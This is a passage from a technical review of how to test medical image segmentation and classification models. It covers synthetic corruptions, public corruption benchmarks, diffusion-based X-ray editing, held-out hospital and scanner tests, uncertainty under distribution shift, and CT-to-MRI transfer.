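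The bias field has a similar problem, because many MRI pipelines include a program called N4 that estimates the field and removes it. Boone and colleagues run N4 first, then add the artificial field and finally standardise the scan, so the field reaches the network. This tests the network alone. The same model might do better in a hospital that runs N4 on every incoming scan, because N4 would remove part of such a field. Altering the raw scans before any preprocessing would test the whole pipeline instead. Either order is defensible, but testers need to state which one they used because each tests something different.

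Some models take several images of the same patient, so the tester must decide which to alter. The artefact test in *MID* applies ghosting (faint repeated copies of the anatomy), Rician noise and motion to only one of two prostate MRI inputs, and leaves the other, a map of how water diffuses through the tissue, unaltered. This is realistic if the patient moved during only one of the scans, but it may be an easier test than altering both, because the network can rely on the unaltered input.

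### Matching the labels and the random draws

Noise, blur, bias fields and gamma changes leave the anatomy where it was, so the reference outline still fits. Rotation does not. Take a round structure 10 mm across that lies 30 mm from the centre of rotation. Turning the scan by 30 degrees moves it by

$$2 \times 30 \times \sin 15^\circ \approx 15.5 \text{ mm}$$

This is more than its own width. If the tester forgets to rotate the reference mask, a perfect prediction scores a Dice of 0.

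Interpolating a rotated mask can also create false labels. In Kujur's images, 0 means background, 1 cytoplasm (the body of the cell) and 2 nucleus. Ordinary interpolation would average a background pixel and a nucleus pixel to 1, creating a strip of cytoplasm that doesn't exist. Taking the label of the nearest pixel avoids this.

Boone and colleagues transformed their masks and found that rotations of up to 30 degrees, combined with shifts of up to 40 mm, had little effect, even though random flipping was the only augmentation used in training. If a similar network performs far worse under rotation alone, the tester should check the masks before concluding that the model is at fault.

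If two methods are tested with different random noise or differently placed random blocks, part of the difference between their scores is due to chance. Hasan and colleagues give every combination of image, type of change and severity its own fixed seed, so they test every method on the same altered images. A tester can then compare the methods image by image.

### Changes that the model has already met

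Developers often alter training images at random so that a network learns from more variety. This augmentation can make a corruption test much easier. Boone and colleagues measured how far their network's Dice score fell on noisy hippocampus scans, averaged over the five noise levels with more weight on the mild ones. The drop was 0.38 without noise in training and 0.01 when training included noise up to the highest test level. Adding noise to one training image in ten was enough to get this benefit. When the training noise was weaker, accuracy fell sharply just above the strongest noise used in training. The drop of 0.01 therefore shows that the network learned to handle this noise at these strengths. It is weak evidence about other faults, because training with noise also helped with some other image changes for the hippocampus, but not consistently for the other tasks.

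Di Salvo and colleagues trained a classifier with their own corruptions as augmentation and measured the gain in AUC on the corrupted test images. The gain was 9.2 percentage points when training included every type of corruption in the test, but 4.0 when they withheld the type being tested. A generic augmentation method that uses no medical knowledge raised AUC by 3.9 points.

Training on a type of corruption does not always make a model robust to it. Kujur's training images included blur, noise, and altered brightness and contrast. At level 5, blur lowered the Dice score of 0.959 by only 0.0008 and noise lowered it to 0.957, but altered contrast lowered it to 0.882. The blur and noise may have been mild, so these results cannot show how much of the robustness to them came from training.

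Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, forbid training on the altered images in their benchmark for this reason. But a developer preparing a model for a clinic has good reason to use augmentation. A reasonable compromise is to list every change used in training and reserve some types of change for testing.

### Three public benchmarks

A corruption benchmark is a fixed set of altered images, or the code to make them, that lets different groups run the same test. The three benchmarks described here use five severity levels, following an earlier benchmark of everyday photographs.

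Boone and colleagues study brain MRI segmentation. They apply 11 changes to test sets of 52 scans for the hippocampus, 132 for the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled chambers) and 159 for white matter hyperintensities (bright lesions linked to ageing and poor blood supply). They published the hippocampus set and the code for making others. The table gives the average Dice loss for a standard network without special augmentation.

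| Change | Hippocampus | Ventricles | White matter lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rician noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gamma above 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Gamma below 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Ghosting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Random motion | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Bias field | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The effect of an image change depends on what the model is meant to detect. A gamma below 1 brings bright values closer together. At γ = 0.3, the most severe level, brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.86 and 0.94, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. White matter lesions, which are bright spots in bright surroundings, therefore lose most of their contrast, while the dark ventricles remain easy to see.

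The changes also caused different kinds of error. Most made the network miss tissue, but ghosting could place a faint copy of the skull over the brain, which the network then labelled as lesions. Boone and colleagues point out that these false lesions are harder to catch than missed tissue, because the total lesion volume can still look normal. Training with all 11 changes cut the average loss from 0.12 to 0.03 for the hippocampus, but only from 0.18 to 0.08 for the lesions.

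Di Salvo and colleagues tested five classification networks on 12 datasets of two-dimensional images from nine imaging techniques, all at 224 × 224 pixels. They compared the networks by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. VGG16 had the highest score on clean images, 80.5%, but fell to 65.9% on the altered ones. A vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, was more robust, falling from 78.9% to 72.0%.

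Imam and colleagues built MediMeta-C to test vision-language models, which process images and text together. It applies seven changes (Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation) at five levels to five datasets, making 175 altered sets. The existing medical models they tested degraded severely. Light retraining on a few clean images from several imaging techniques made one of them more robust.

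Imam and colleagues criticise MedMNIST-C for its low resolution and for altering images differently for each imaging technique. The second criticism is debatable. Using the same seven changes throughout makes the techniques easier to compare, but zoom blur comes from a camera lens moving during exposure, and a chest X-ray has no obvious equivalent. As evidence that their altered images are realistic, they show that these differ from the clean images in brightness and in a network's internal features, but any strong change would produce such differences, even an unrealistic one.

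*Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) used the same benchmark to test whether 16 vision-language models could recognise bad images, by having them rate image quality from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6% on average, but altered brightness lowered them by only 0.8%, and some models rated corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones. Such models are therefore a poor substitute for a person for checking severity levels.

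### Thirteen paired conditions on blood smears

Hasan and colleagues provide a good example of a controlled comparison. They trained classifiers to sort blood-smear images into four classes and tested them on 3,242 images from a separate collection. They used 13 test conditions, one with clean images and 12 with changes in blur, brightness, stain colour or noise, each at three levels. They compared a single-network baseline, Monte Carlo dropout and two versions of an evidential network, which estimates the amount of evidence for each class. Only one version has a training penalty on evidence for wrong classes. They trained each method five times from different random starts.

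All four methods were more than 99.8% accurate on clean images, so that test could not distinguish them. On altered images, the evidential network without the penalty was the most accurate under blur (98.9%, averaged over the three levels) and noise (52.6%), the baseline under brightness changes (89.4%), and dropout under stain changes (72.3%). The order was different when the methods were ranked by how well their uncertainty identified errors. The baseline was best under blur and brightness changes, dropout under stain changes, and the evidential network with the penalty under noise.

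The researchers ran 390 paired comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With five training runs per method, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 0.0625, so no result could have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. Pairing the images removed one source of random variation, but it could not make up for so few training runs.

The severity levels also overlap. At level s, the blur width is a random value between 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.5s pixels, so an image can be less blurred at level 3 than at level 1. This doesn't bias the comparison between methods, which are all tested on the same image, but it makes the effect of severity look more gradual than it is. Hasan and colleagues describe their changes as stress tests and don't claim that they reproduce a particular microscope.

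### A degradation study on simulated brain tumours

Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal tested tumour segmentation under eight image changes at five severity levels. They used 60 scans from a program that simulates heads with tumours, so they know the true outlines exactly, but they accept that the task is easier than with real patients. They also state that level 3 represents moderate clinical degradation, which is hard to verify because the study includes no real scans.

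Several levels of noise are necessary because testing only the mildest can make noise seem harmless. For the better of their two networks, the Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.990 on clean images and barely changed at noise levels 1 and 2 (0.989 and 0.986), but it fell to 0.486, 0.193 and 0.089 at levels 3 to 5.

They then used Monte Carlo dropout to measure uncertainty at level 3 on 120 slices that contain tumour. The table shows the Dice score and a score for how well predictive entropy separated failed slices (Dice below 0.65) from the rest. For the separation score, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column is the correlation between entropy and error across all slices.

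| Change at level 3 | Dice | Failure detection | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.911 | 0.843 | 0.53 |
| Gamma change | 0.205 | 0.992 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.948 | 0.109 | −0.16 |
| Zero patches | 0.793 | 0.293 | −0.29 |
| Brightness | 0.981 | no failures | −0.07 |

Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal emphasise the result for noise and conclude that failures need not be silent. This holds for noise and gamma changes. Under zero patches, entropy did worse than chance, so failed slices tended to look more certain than successful ones. The low figure for blur rests on very few failures, but the correlations, which use every slice, are also slightly negative for blur and patches. Testing with noise alone would have made entropy look dependable.

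In the study, the Dice score under level 3 noise is 0.486 for a single run of the network and 0.911 for the average of 30 dropout runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the averaging, but the first score covers all 400 test slices and the second only the 120 with tumour, so the choice of slices could account for part of the gap.

### Editing disease in and out of an X-ray

The operations so far change how a scan looks but cannot add a disease or remove one. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, do this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image that fits a text description. They trained theirs on 487,680 chest X-rays. To edit a real X-ray, the method works as follows:

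1. Add noise to the X-ray in many small steps, storing every intermediate version.
2. Remove the noise step by step. Inside an "edit mask", follow a text prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process". Elsewhere, remove the noise without a prompt, so that the edited area blends into its surroundings.
3. After each step, restore the stored original inside a "keep mask".
4. Discard the result if the change in the image doesn't match the change in the text closely enough, as judged by a separate network.

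Inside the edit mask, the model makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + 15\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

The keep mask is needed because diffusion models learn accidental associations. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) with a chest drain, so the two usually appear together in X-rays. An older editing method that uses only a prompt removed the drain along with the pneumothorax.

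Researchers tested whether a classifier trained to detect pneumothorax relied on the association between the disease and chest drains. It was 93.3% accurate on ordinary test images, which included only 16 cases with a drain but no pneumothorax. The researchers made 628 more by editing out the disease and keeping the drain, and accuracy on these was 17.9%. The classifier had largely learned to detect drains. They also tested a Covid-19 classifier trained on positive and negative X-rays from different sources. It was 99.1% accurate on similar data but only 5.5% accurate on 2,774 positive images from which the researchers had removed the signs of disease. These edits change the correct label from positive to negative, so the tester has to update it. Since every edited image is negative, the test measures only false alarms.

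The editing itself could have lowered the classifiers' scores. To check this, Pérez-García and colleagues ran stronger models, trained on better data, on the same images. The stronger Covid-19 model scored 74.4% on the original test and 76.0% on the edited images, which is good evidence that the editing was not the cause. The stronger pneumothorax model fell from 93.7% to 81.7%, a much smaller drop than the first pneumothorax model's.

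The evidence is less clear for segmentation. The researchers added pacemakers to X-rays of healthy lungs and kept the original lung outlines as the reference. The Dice score fell from 0.974 to 0.850 for a model trained mostly on healthy people, and from 0.955 to 0.873 for one trained on many diseases. The second drop could reflect a real weakness or small unwanted changes at the edge of the lung, and it is not possible to determine which from this test. The approach also requires the anatomy to stay in place. An enlarged heart would push into the area marked as lung, so the original outlines would no longer be correct.

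## Testing on other hospitals and scanners

Testing a model on scans from a hospital, scanner vendor or imaging protocol not used in training gives a more realistic score than testing it on altered images, because the scans differ from the training data in real ways and not only in those someone thought to program. However, the reason for a drop in score is harder to find.

### Building a held-out site test

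1. Choose what to hold out (a hospital, a vendor or a protocol) and keep every scan from it out of training, including scans without labels.
2. Set aside some scans from the training sites as an in-distribution test set. The loss under shift is the difference between the model's scores on the two test sets.
3. Divide the scans by patient, so that nobody appears in both training and testing.
4. Compare the sites' patients, diseases, scanner settings and annotation rules.
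5. Fix the model and its alarm threshold using data from the training sites only.
6. Report each held-out site separately, because an average can hide one where the model fails.

Dividing the data by patient matters because two scans of the same heart look alike, so the second is an easy test for a network trained on the first. Even separately published datasets can share patients. *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation* merged the heart MRI datasets from two related competitions and had to remove duplicate patients by their anonymised IDs. Anyone who trained on one dataset and used the other as an external test set would have tested partly on training patients.

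A test at a new hospital should keep the threshold tuned on the original images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from one American source (NIH) and tested on another (CheXpert). Its average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But at the threshold tuned on NIH images, the share of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. A tester who retuned the threshold on CheXpert images would have missed this failure.

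### The M&Ms heart scans

In the 2020 M&Ms competition, entrants segmented the heart's two ventricles and the muscle around the left one on MRI. *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation* (Campello, Gkontra et al., 2021) describes the competition's 375 scans, which came from six hospitals that each used one vendor's scanner.

| Vendor | Hospital | Labelled training scans | Test scans | Healthy volunteers | Pixel width |
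|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Vall d'Hebron, Barcelona | 75 | 16 | 23% | 1.32 mm |
| Siemens | McGill, Montreal | 0 | 24 | 10% | 0.98 mm |
| Philips | Sagrada Familia, Barcelona | 50 | 19 | 45% | 1.20 mm |
| Philips | Eppendorf, Hamburg | 25 | 21 | 63% | 1.45 mm |
| GE | Dexeus, Barcelona | 0 (25 unlabelled) | 40 | 28% | 1.36 mm |
| Canon | Creu Blanca, Barcelona | 0 | 40 | 28% | 0.85 mm |

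The 56 test scans from the three hospitals with labelled training scans are the in-distribution set. The Montreal scans test models on a new hospital with a familiar vendor. The teams had unlabelled GE images and no Canon images.

Before the final test, however, each team could submit a model up to seven times for scoring on 40 validation scans, ten of them from Canon. A team could therefore pick the version that did best on Canon without seeing a Canon image. The limit of seven submissions kept this advantage small, but a stricter test would give no feedback from the held-out vendor.

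Averaged over the three heart structures, the winning entry had a Dice score of 0.891 on the two vendors with labelled training scans and 0.876 on both GE and Canon. A plain network without augmentation scored 0.870 on the two vendors with labelled scans, 0.818 on GE and 0.859 on Canon. The weakest entry scored 0.755 on GE but only 0.377 on Canon, so testing on GE alone would have made it look far safer than it was.

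The winning team also ran a harder test, with training scans from a single vendor. Full, Isensee and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI*, trained on 50 patients at a time and held out 25 from each vendor. With basic augmentation, the Dice scores were:

| Training patients | Tested on Siemens | Tested on Philips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Siemens | 0.890 | 0.841 |
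| 50 Philips | 0.613 | 0.902 |
| 25 of each (average of two mixes) | 0.885 | 0.902 |

Training on scans from both vendors gave almost the same performance on each vendor as training on that vendor alone, and it removed the large drop. The effect of changing vendors depended on the direction of the change. Compared with a model trained on the same vendor as the test scans, a model trained on the other vendor scored 0.06 lower on Philips scans and 0.28 lower on Siemens scans.

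Full and colleagues could not explain the asymmetry, but differences in disease between the hospitals may be part of the reason. At the Siemens hospital that supplied the training scans, 37 of 96 people had dilated cardiomyopathy, which enlarges the heart, and 12 had an abnormal right ventricle. At the two Philips hospitals, 5 of 125 people had dilated cardiomyopathy and none had an abnormal right ventricle, so a network trained on Philips scans had few examples of enlarged hearts to learn from. Image appearance probably matters too, because Philips-trained networks did better on Siemens scans when the researchers combined heavy augmentation with batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the values inside a network.

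### Other things that change with the hospital

A new hospital usually has different patients and reference outlines as well as a different scanner. In the M&Ms challenge, a clinician at each hospital drew the outlines, then four researchers working in pairs revised them all to one set of rules. This made the outlines more consistent, but the organisers could not remove the differences between the hospitals' patients.

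Vall d'Hebron and the Montreal hospital both use Siemens scanners, but the teams' models did worse in Montreal. Campello and colleagues attribute this to the lack of Montreal scans in training and to Montreal's scanner, which is a different model with a magnet twice as strong. Some of the drop could also come from harder cases. The teams' models did best on healthy people and patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, who make up 61% of the scans from Vall d'Hebron and 10% of those from Montreal. Comparing patients with the same disease would help separate these explanations, though Montreal has only 29 scans in all.

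The problem is worse for GE and Canon, because each vendor's scanners were used at only one hospital. No analysis of these data can separate the effect of the Canon scanner from that of the Creu Blanca clinic. Separating them would require at least two hospitals per vendor, with similar patients.

Labels can even make a model look better on data from another hospital. The chest X-ray network that missed nearly all the edema in CheXpert had its AUC over ten findings rise from 0.829 to 0.893 on a third dataset, VinDr-CXR. The likely reason is that several readers agreed on the VinDr labels, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made more mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several networks across several datasets and found that the drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on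 the network.

The cleanest way to isolate a scanner's effect is to scan the same material on several machines. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) did this with 48 slides of stained tissue and five slide scanners, then cut out 480 matching regions. The scanners overlapped so much that they seemed alike when they plotted the colours of all the images together, but most separated clearly when they compared each region with its own copy from a reference scanner.

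They then ran a segmentation network on all five copies and measured how well its outlines agreed. The Dice score averaged 0.849 across pairs of scanners and was 0.756 for the worst pair. Since the tissue was identical, differences between patients cannot explain the disagreement. The score measures consistency rather than accuracy, and when Ryu and colleagues rewarded consistency too heavily in training, the outlines agreed better but segmentation got worse. The design is also easier to use with slides than with people, who would have to be scanned again on each machine, with extra radiation for CT.

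### Uncertainty on Dutch and Swedish slides

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that every scan from a new hospital is technically out-of-distribution, but only some of the segmentations fail. A useful uncertainty estimate therefore has to identify the failed segmentations even when all the scans are unfamiliar.

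Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this in pathology, in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*. They trained networks to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from two Dutch centres. They then tested the networks on small patches from 129 other Dutch slides and from 114 slides from a Swedish centre with partly different scanners. The shift was mild. A single network had an AUC of 0.975 and an accuracy of 91.4% (at a threshold of 0.5) on the Dutch patches, compared with 0.968 and 91.8% on the Swedish ones.

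They compared the single-network baseline with Monte Carlo dropout (50 runs), a deep ensemble of five networks, and test-time augmentation, which runs one network on 50 randomly altered copies of each patch. The table shows how well each method's uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones, where a score of 0.5 is chance. "Sample mean" is the researchers' own formula, which depends only on how far the average tumour probability is from 0.5.

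| Method | Dutch, either formula | Swedish, entropy | Swedish, sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.622 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.807 | 0.761 | 0.788 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.818 | 0.766 | 0.791 |

Every method became worse at finding errors, even though accuracy had not fallen. The single network using entropy declined the least, and it overtook the ensemble, which had performed best on the Dutch slides.

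Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' conclusion that their own formula copes better with the shift is doubtful. With two classes, their formula and entropy both depend only on how far the average probability lies from 0.5, so they should rank the patches in the same order and get the same score, as they do on the Dutch slides. The gap on the Swedish slides suggests a mistake, or that the two columns were computed from different predictions. Either way, the ensemble's lead over one network on the Swedish slides was at most 0.012.

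The type of cancer made a much larger difference than the country. Within the Swedish slides, the network's AUC was 0.982 for ductal cancer, the common type, and 0.899 for lobular cancer, which is rarer and harder for pathologists to see. The ensemble's score for finding errors was 0.842 on ductal patches and 0.678 on lobular ones. A hospital with few lobular cases could therefore get a reassuring result from a site test but learn almost nothing about how the network performs on lobular cancer.

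### Uncertainty on endoscopy images

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, studied a much larger drop. They trained ensembles of five networks to sort 6,746 images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. In one experiment they split the images at random. In the other they split them by pixel size rather than by hospital, training on the most common size and testing on all the others, as a stand-in for a change of equipment.

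| | Random split | Split by image size |
|---|---|---|
| Images for training and validation | 5,396 | 837 |
| Test images | 1,350 | 5,909 |
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.723 |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.015 | 0.172 |
| Mean entropy of correct predictions | 0.095 | 0.290 |
| Mean entropy of wrong predictions | 0.509 | 0.406 |

Under the shift, the model became less certain of its correct predictions and more certain of its wrong ones. Entropy still helped somewhat to tell them apart. A random wrong prediction had higher entropy than a random correct one about 65% of the time, based on the effect size the researchers report.

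They also tried letting the model answer only when its entropy was low. On the most confident quarter of the shifted images, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. But the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter, and these would be silent failures because nobody would check them. Across all the shifted images, it caught fewer than half of the abnormal ones (the paper gives both 41.7% and 46.1%). Rescaling the outputs with some labelled images from the new sizes cut the gap between confidence and accuracy to about 0.04. It left the AUC unchanged, so the model was no better at separating abnormal images from normal ones.

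The fall from 0.994 to 0.723 doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. The second model had less than a sixth of the training images, and image size may be correlated with the part of the gut or the kind of disease. The collection also doesn't record which images come from the same patient, so the random split may have put one patient's images on both sides of the split and inflated the 0.994. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues acknowledge that the causes are mixed but argue that a shortage of data alone would not make the model miss disease while still classifying most normal images correctly. This argument is suggestive at best, and training another model on 837 images of mixed sizes would be a more direct check.

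### Whether altered images can stand in for real sites

Collecting labelled scans from other hospitals is slow, so testing with artificial noise and blur would save a lot of work if the results predicted performance on those scans. The strongest evidence that artificial corruptions can predict real-world performance comes from driving images. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested segmentation models trained on ordinary street scenes. They tested each model on clear images with 15 artificial corruptions at the middle severity level, and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. Across models, the correlation between the two average scores was 0.759. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, reaches the same conclusion.

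The average hides large differences between individual corruptions:

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A corruption can therefore resemble the real change and still be a poor predictor, or be a good predictor without resembling it. This is a problem for anyone who chooses corruptions by how realistic they look.

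A correlation of 0.759 also leaves about 42% of the variation between models unexplained. Because it is based on the models' order rather than their scores, a tester could use it to guess which of two models will do better in bad weather, but not how well either will do. Some of the correlation may only reflect that good models tend to do well on everything.

There are other reasons not to apply the figure to medicine. The real photographs showed similar streets and the same kinds of object, so mainly the weather and light had changed. A new hospital can have different diseases and annotation rules, which artificial corruptions such as blur cannot imitate. The driving study also measured only accuracy, so it gives no evidence that artificial corruptions can predict how a model's uncertainty will behave.

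Earlier work on everyday photographs had suggested the opposite. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. They asked whether a model did better under shift than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. This is a stricter question than whether two scores rise together, so both results can be right.

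In medicine, the most direct comparisons of real and simulated corruption concern software that removes motion artefacts from MRI. *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction* (2025) compares scans of people who moved with scans in which the movement was simulated. The software removed the simulated artefacts almost completely but left visible ringing in the real scans, even though the simulated artefacts were at least as severe. Testing on simulated motion alone would have overstated the software's quality. *NIMARC-MRI* (2026) also reports good correction of simulated motion in abdominal scans but no improvement on 25 real cases, where the average quality rating was 4.06 with correction and 4.04 without. This is weaker evidence because most of the real cases had only mild artefacts, so there was little to improve.

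Simulation can also overstate how much accuracy a model will lose. In *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making*, a study of plant disease, a classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.47 to 0.61 on artificially overexposed photographs but at least 0.95 on photographs taken in too much light. Because simulation can err in either direction, a tester can't assume that a model will do at least as well on real images as on simulated ones, or correct the simulated score by a fixed amount.

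Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) come closest to running both tests on the same diagnostic models in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*. They tested twelve large pathology models and two older networks. For each of 11 image changes, they searched for the most damaging version within a set limit. Separately, they grouped each dataset's images by similarity, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. Two of the large models, Virchow2 and UNI2, did well on both tests, and the older networks did badly on both. The two tests agreed less closely for the models in between. The largest models did well on unfamiliar groups, but their size gave them no advantage under image changes.

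This mildly supports using altered images to weed out weak models. However, the groups are not hospitals, and Yajnik and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two tests. Neither their results nor the MRI studies give a medical figure to compare with the 0.759 from driving.

### What each test can replace

Altered images can replace a site test when the question is narrow, such as how much noise a model tolerates or whether a change in training has fixed its sensitivity to blur. They are also the only practical way to test how a model handles an image fault too rare to appear in a few hundred hospital scans. However, they cannot predict a model's score at a particular hospital. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* similarly calls validation at several sites the gold standard and corruption tests a reasonable start for groups that cannot get outside data.

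Testing at a real site can also check the choice of model, which in-distribution data cannot do. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), two networks for detecting pneumothorax on chest X-rays ranked in the opposite order when tested on data from outside the training source. But results from one outside hospital may not hold at others. The prostate model that Joham and colleagues tested did almost as well at one outside site as at its home site but failed badly at another, so a developer who had tested only at the first outside site would have had no warning of the failure.

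Testing on scans from other hospitals and testing on altered images are most useful together. If a model does worse at a new hospital, a tester can measure the noise, resolution and contrast of its scans, alter the in-distribution test images to match, and run the model again. If the score falls by about as much as it did at the new hospital, image quality is the likely cause, and augmentation or better preprocessing may help. If the score hardly changes, the tester can next check for differences in the patients and the labels.

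## Testing across modalities, from CT to MRI

A new CT scanner may produce noisier or blurrier images, but bone is still brighter than muscle, and muscle brighter than fat. On MRI, that order can reverse. The shapes are still similar to those in the CT images a network was trained on, but the contrast between neighbouring tissues, one of the main features the network learned to use, is different.

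### Brightness in CT and MRI

CT brightness follows the Hounsfield scale, which has water and air as its fixed points. If μ is how strongly a tissue weakens the X-ray beam, its value is

$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

On any well-calibrated CT scanner, water has a value of 0 and air −1,000. Fat is near −100, most soft organs are a few tens above 0, and dense bone can exceed 1,000. Unless the patient has received contrast dye, the liver has about the same value on every such scanner, so a network can rely on it.

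MRI has no fixed brightness scale like CT's. A tissue's brightness depends on how its protons respond to the magnetic field and on the timings the operator chooses, known as the sequence. Fluid is dark on a T1-weighted image and bright on a T2-weighted one. Pixel values also have no fixed unit, so the same liver might average 300 on one machine and 900 on another. The hard outer shell of a vertebra has the same shape on CT and MRI, but it is white on CT and black on both T1- and T2-weighted images.

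Standardising each scan cancels differences of scale, as shown earlier, but not a reversal. Multiplying brightness by −1 gives

$$\frac{-x - (-\mu)}{\text{sd}} = -\frac{x - \mu}{\text{sd}}$$

(here μ is the mean brightness), so every light tissue becomes dark and every dark tissue light.

### Turning MRI scans into negatives

If reversed contrast causes much of the failure, reversing it again should help. Häntze, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Improve Cross-Modality Segmentation by Treating T1-Weighted MRI Images as Inverted CT Scans* (2024), using one T1 and one T2 scan from each of 100 kidney cancer patients. They replaced each brightness value x with max + min − x, where max and min are the highest and lowest values in the scan. Inverting the scan also turns the black air around the patient white, so in a third version they set the darkest 1% of the original values back to black.

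They ran TotalSegmentator, a widely used CT segmentation network, on all three versions and scored 24 abdominal structures. They also ran a kidney tumour network they had trained on 1,012 CT scans. The table gives the mean Dice scores.

| Target and scan | Unaltered | Inverted | Inverted, black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 structures, T1 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 24 structures, T2 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
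| Kidney tumour, T1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Kidney tumour, T2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Each row uses the same patients and the same network, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.53 on T1 scans comes entirely from the change in brightness. About half of the rise comes from the black background, which helped even with organs in the middle of the body.

The kidney network's scores give only a rough estimate of how much of the failure is due to contrast, because the CT and MRI scans show different patients. On CT the network scored about 0.9 for kidney tissue and 0.73 for tumours. On unaltered T1 scans it scored at most 0.03 for kidney tissue, and inversion with a black background raised this to between 0.71 and 0.76. Inversion recovered about 80% of the loss for kidney tissue, but only about 55% for tumours. The network still segmented small tumours poorly, with a Dice score of 0.22 for tumours below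 the median volume of 29 cm³ and 0.62 for those above it.

Inverting the T2 scans made the results worse. Häntze and colleagues think this is because water is bright on T2, which already makes most organs brighter than their surroundings, as they often are on CT. A change from CT to MRI is therefore several different shifts, depending on the sequence. Averaging the unaltered T1 and T2 scans would give a Dice score of 0.16 for the 24 structures and hide a sevenfold difference between the sequences.

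The reference outlines for the 24 structures came from another network rather than from radiologists, so the absolute scores are uncertain. The comparison between columns is more reliable because all three versions of a scan share the same reference.

### Designing the test

AMOS, the abdominal collection that Javanbakhat and colleagues used, shows what a tester has to match. Its public part has 300 CT and 60 MRI scans with labels for 15 organs, according to *MRSegmentator* (2024), which describes a network for both modalities. AMOS was also the basis of a 2022 competition. One of its tasks required a single algorithm for CT and MRI, as *Multi-Modality Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation with Deep Supervised 3D Segmentation Model* (2022) explains. A modality test uses the collection differently, by keeping every MRI scan out of training:

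1. Keep only the organs that both sets label, and check that the labelling rules agree.
2. Restrict both sets to the same part of the body.
3. Give all scans the same orientation and voxel spacing.
4. Choose a brightness scaling that makes sense for both modalities, and report it.
5. Record the sequence of every MRI scan and report each sequence separately.
6. Run the network on held-out CT scans, and run a network trained on MRI on the same MRI test scans.

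The labels in AMOS complicate testing from CT to MRI. *MID* lists 15 labelled organs for the dataset's CT scans but 13 for its MRI scans, and *MRSegmentator* excludes the bladder because of suspected labelling errors. Datasets can also differ in where one organ ends and the next begins. Hémon and colleagues tested their network on scans whose labels counted the first part of the duodenum as stomach and the rest as small bowel. The network scored 0.690 for stomach with duodenum and 0.477 for small bowel, but 0.735 when they merged everything into one region. Part of the apparent error therefore came from a difference in how the boundary was defined.

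For the second step, the tester needs a rule for organs that a scan cuts off or leaves out. Hémon and colleagues score only the structures present in the reference. This avoids penalizing the network for segmenting organs that incomplete labels omit, but it also misses any organ the network marks that is not in the scan.

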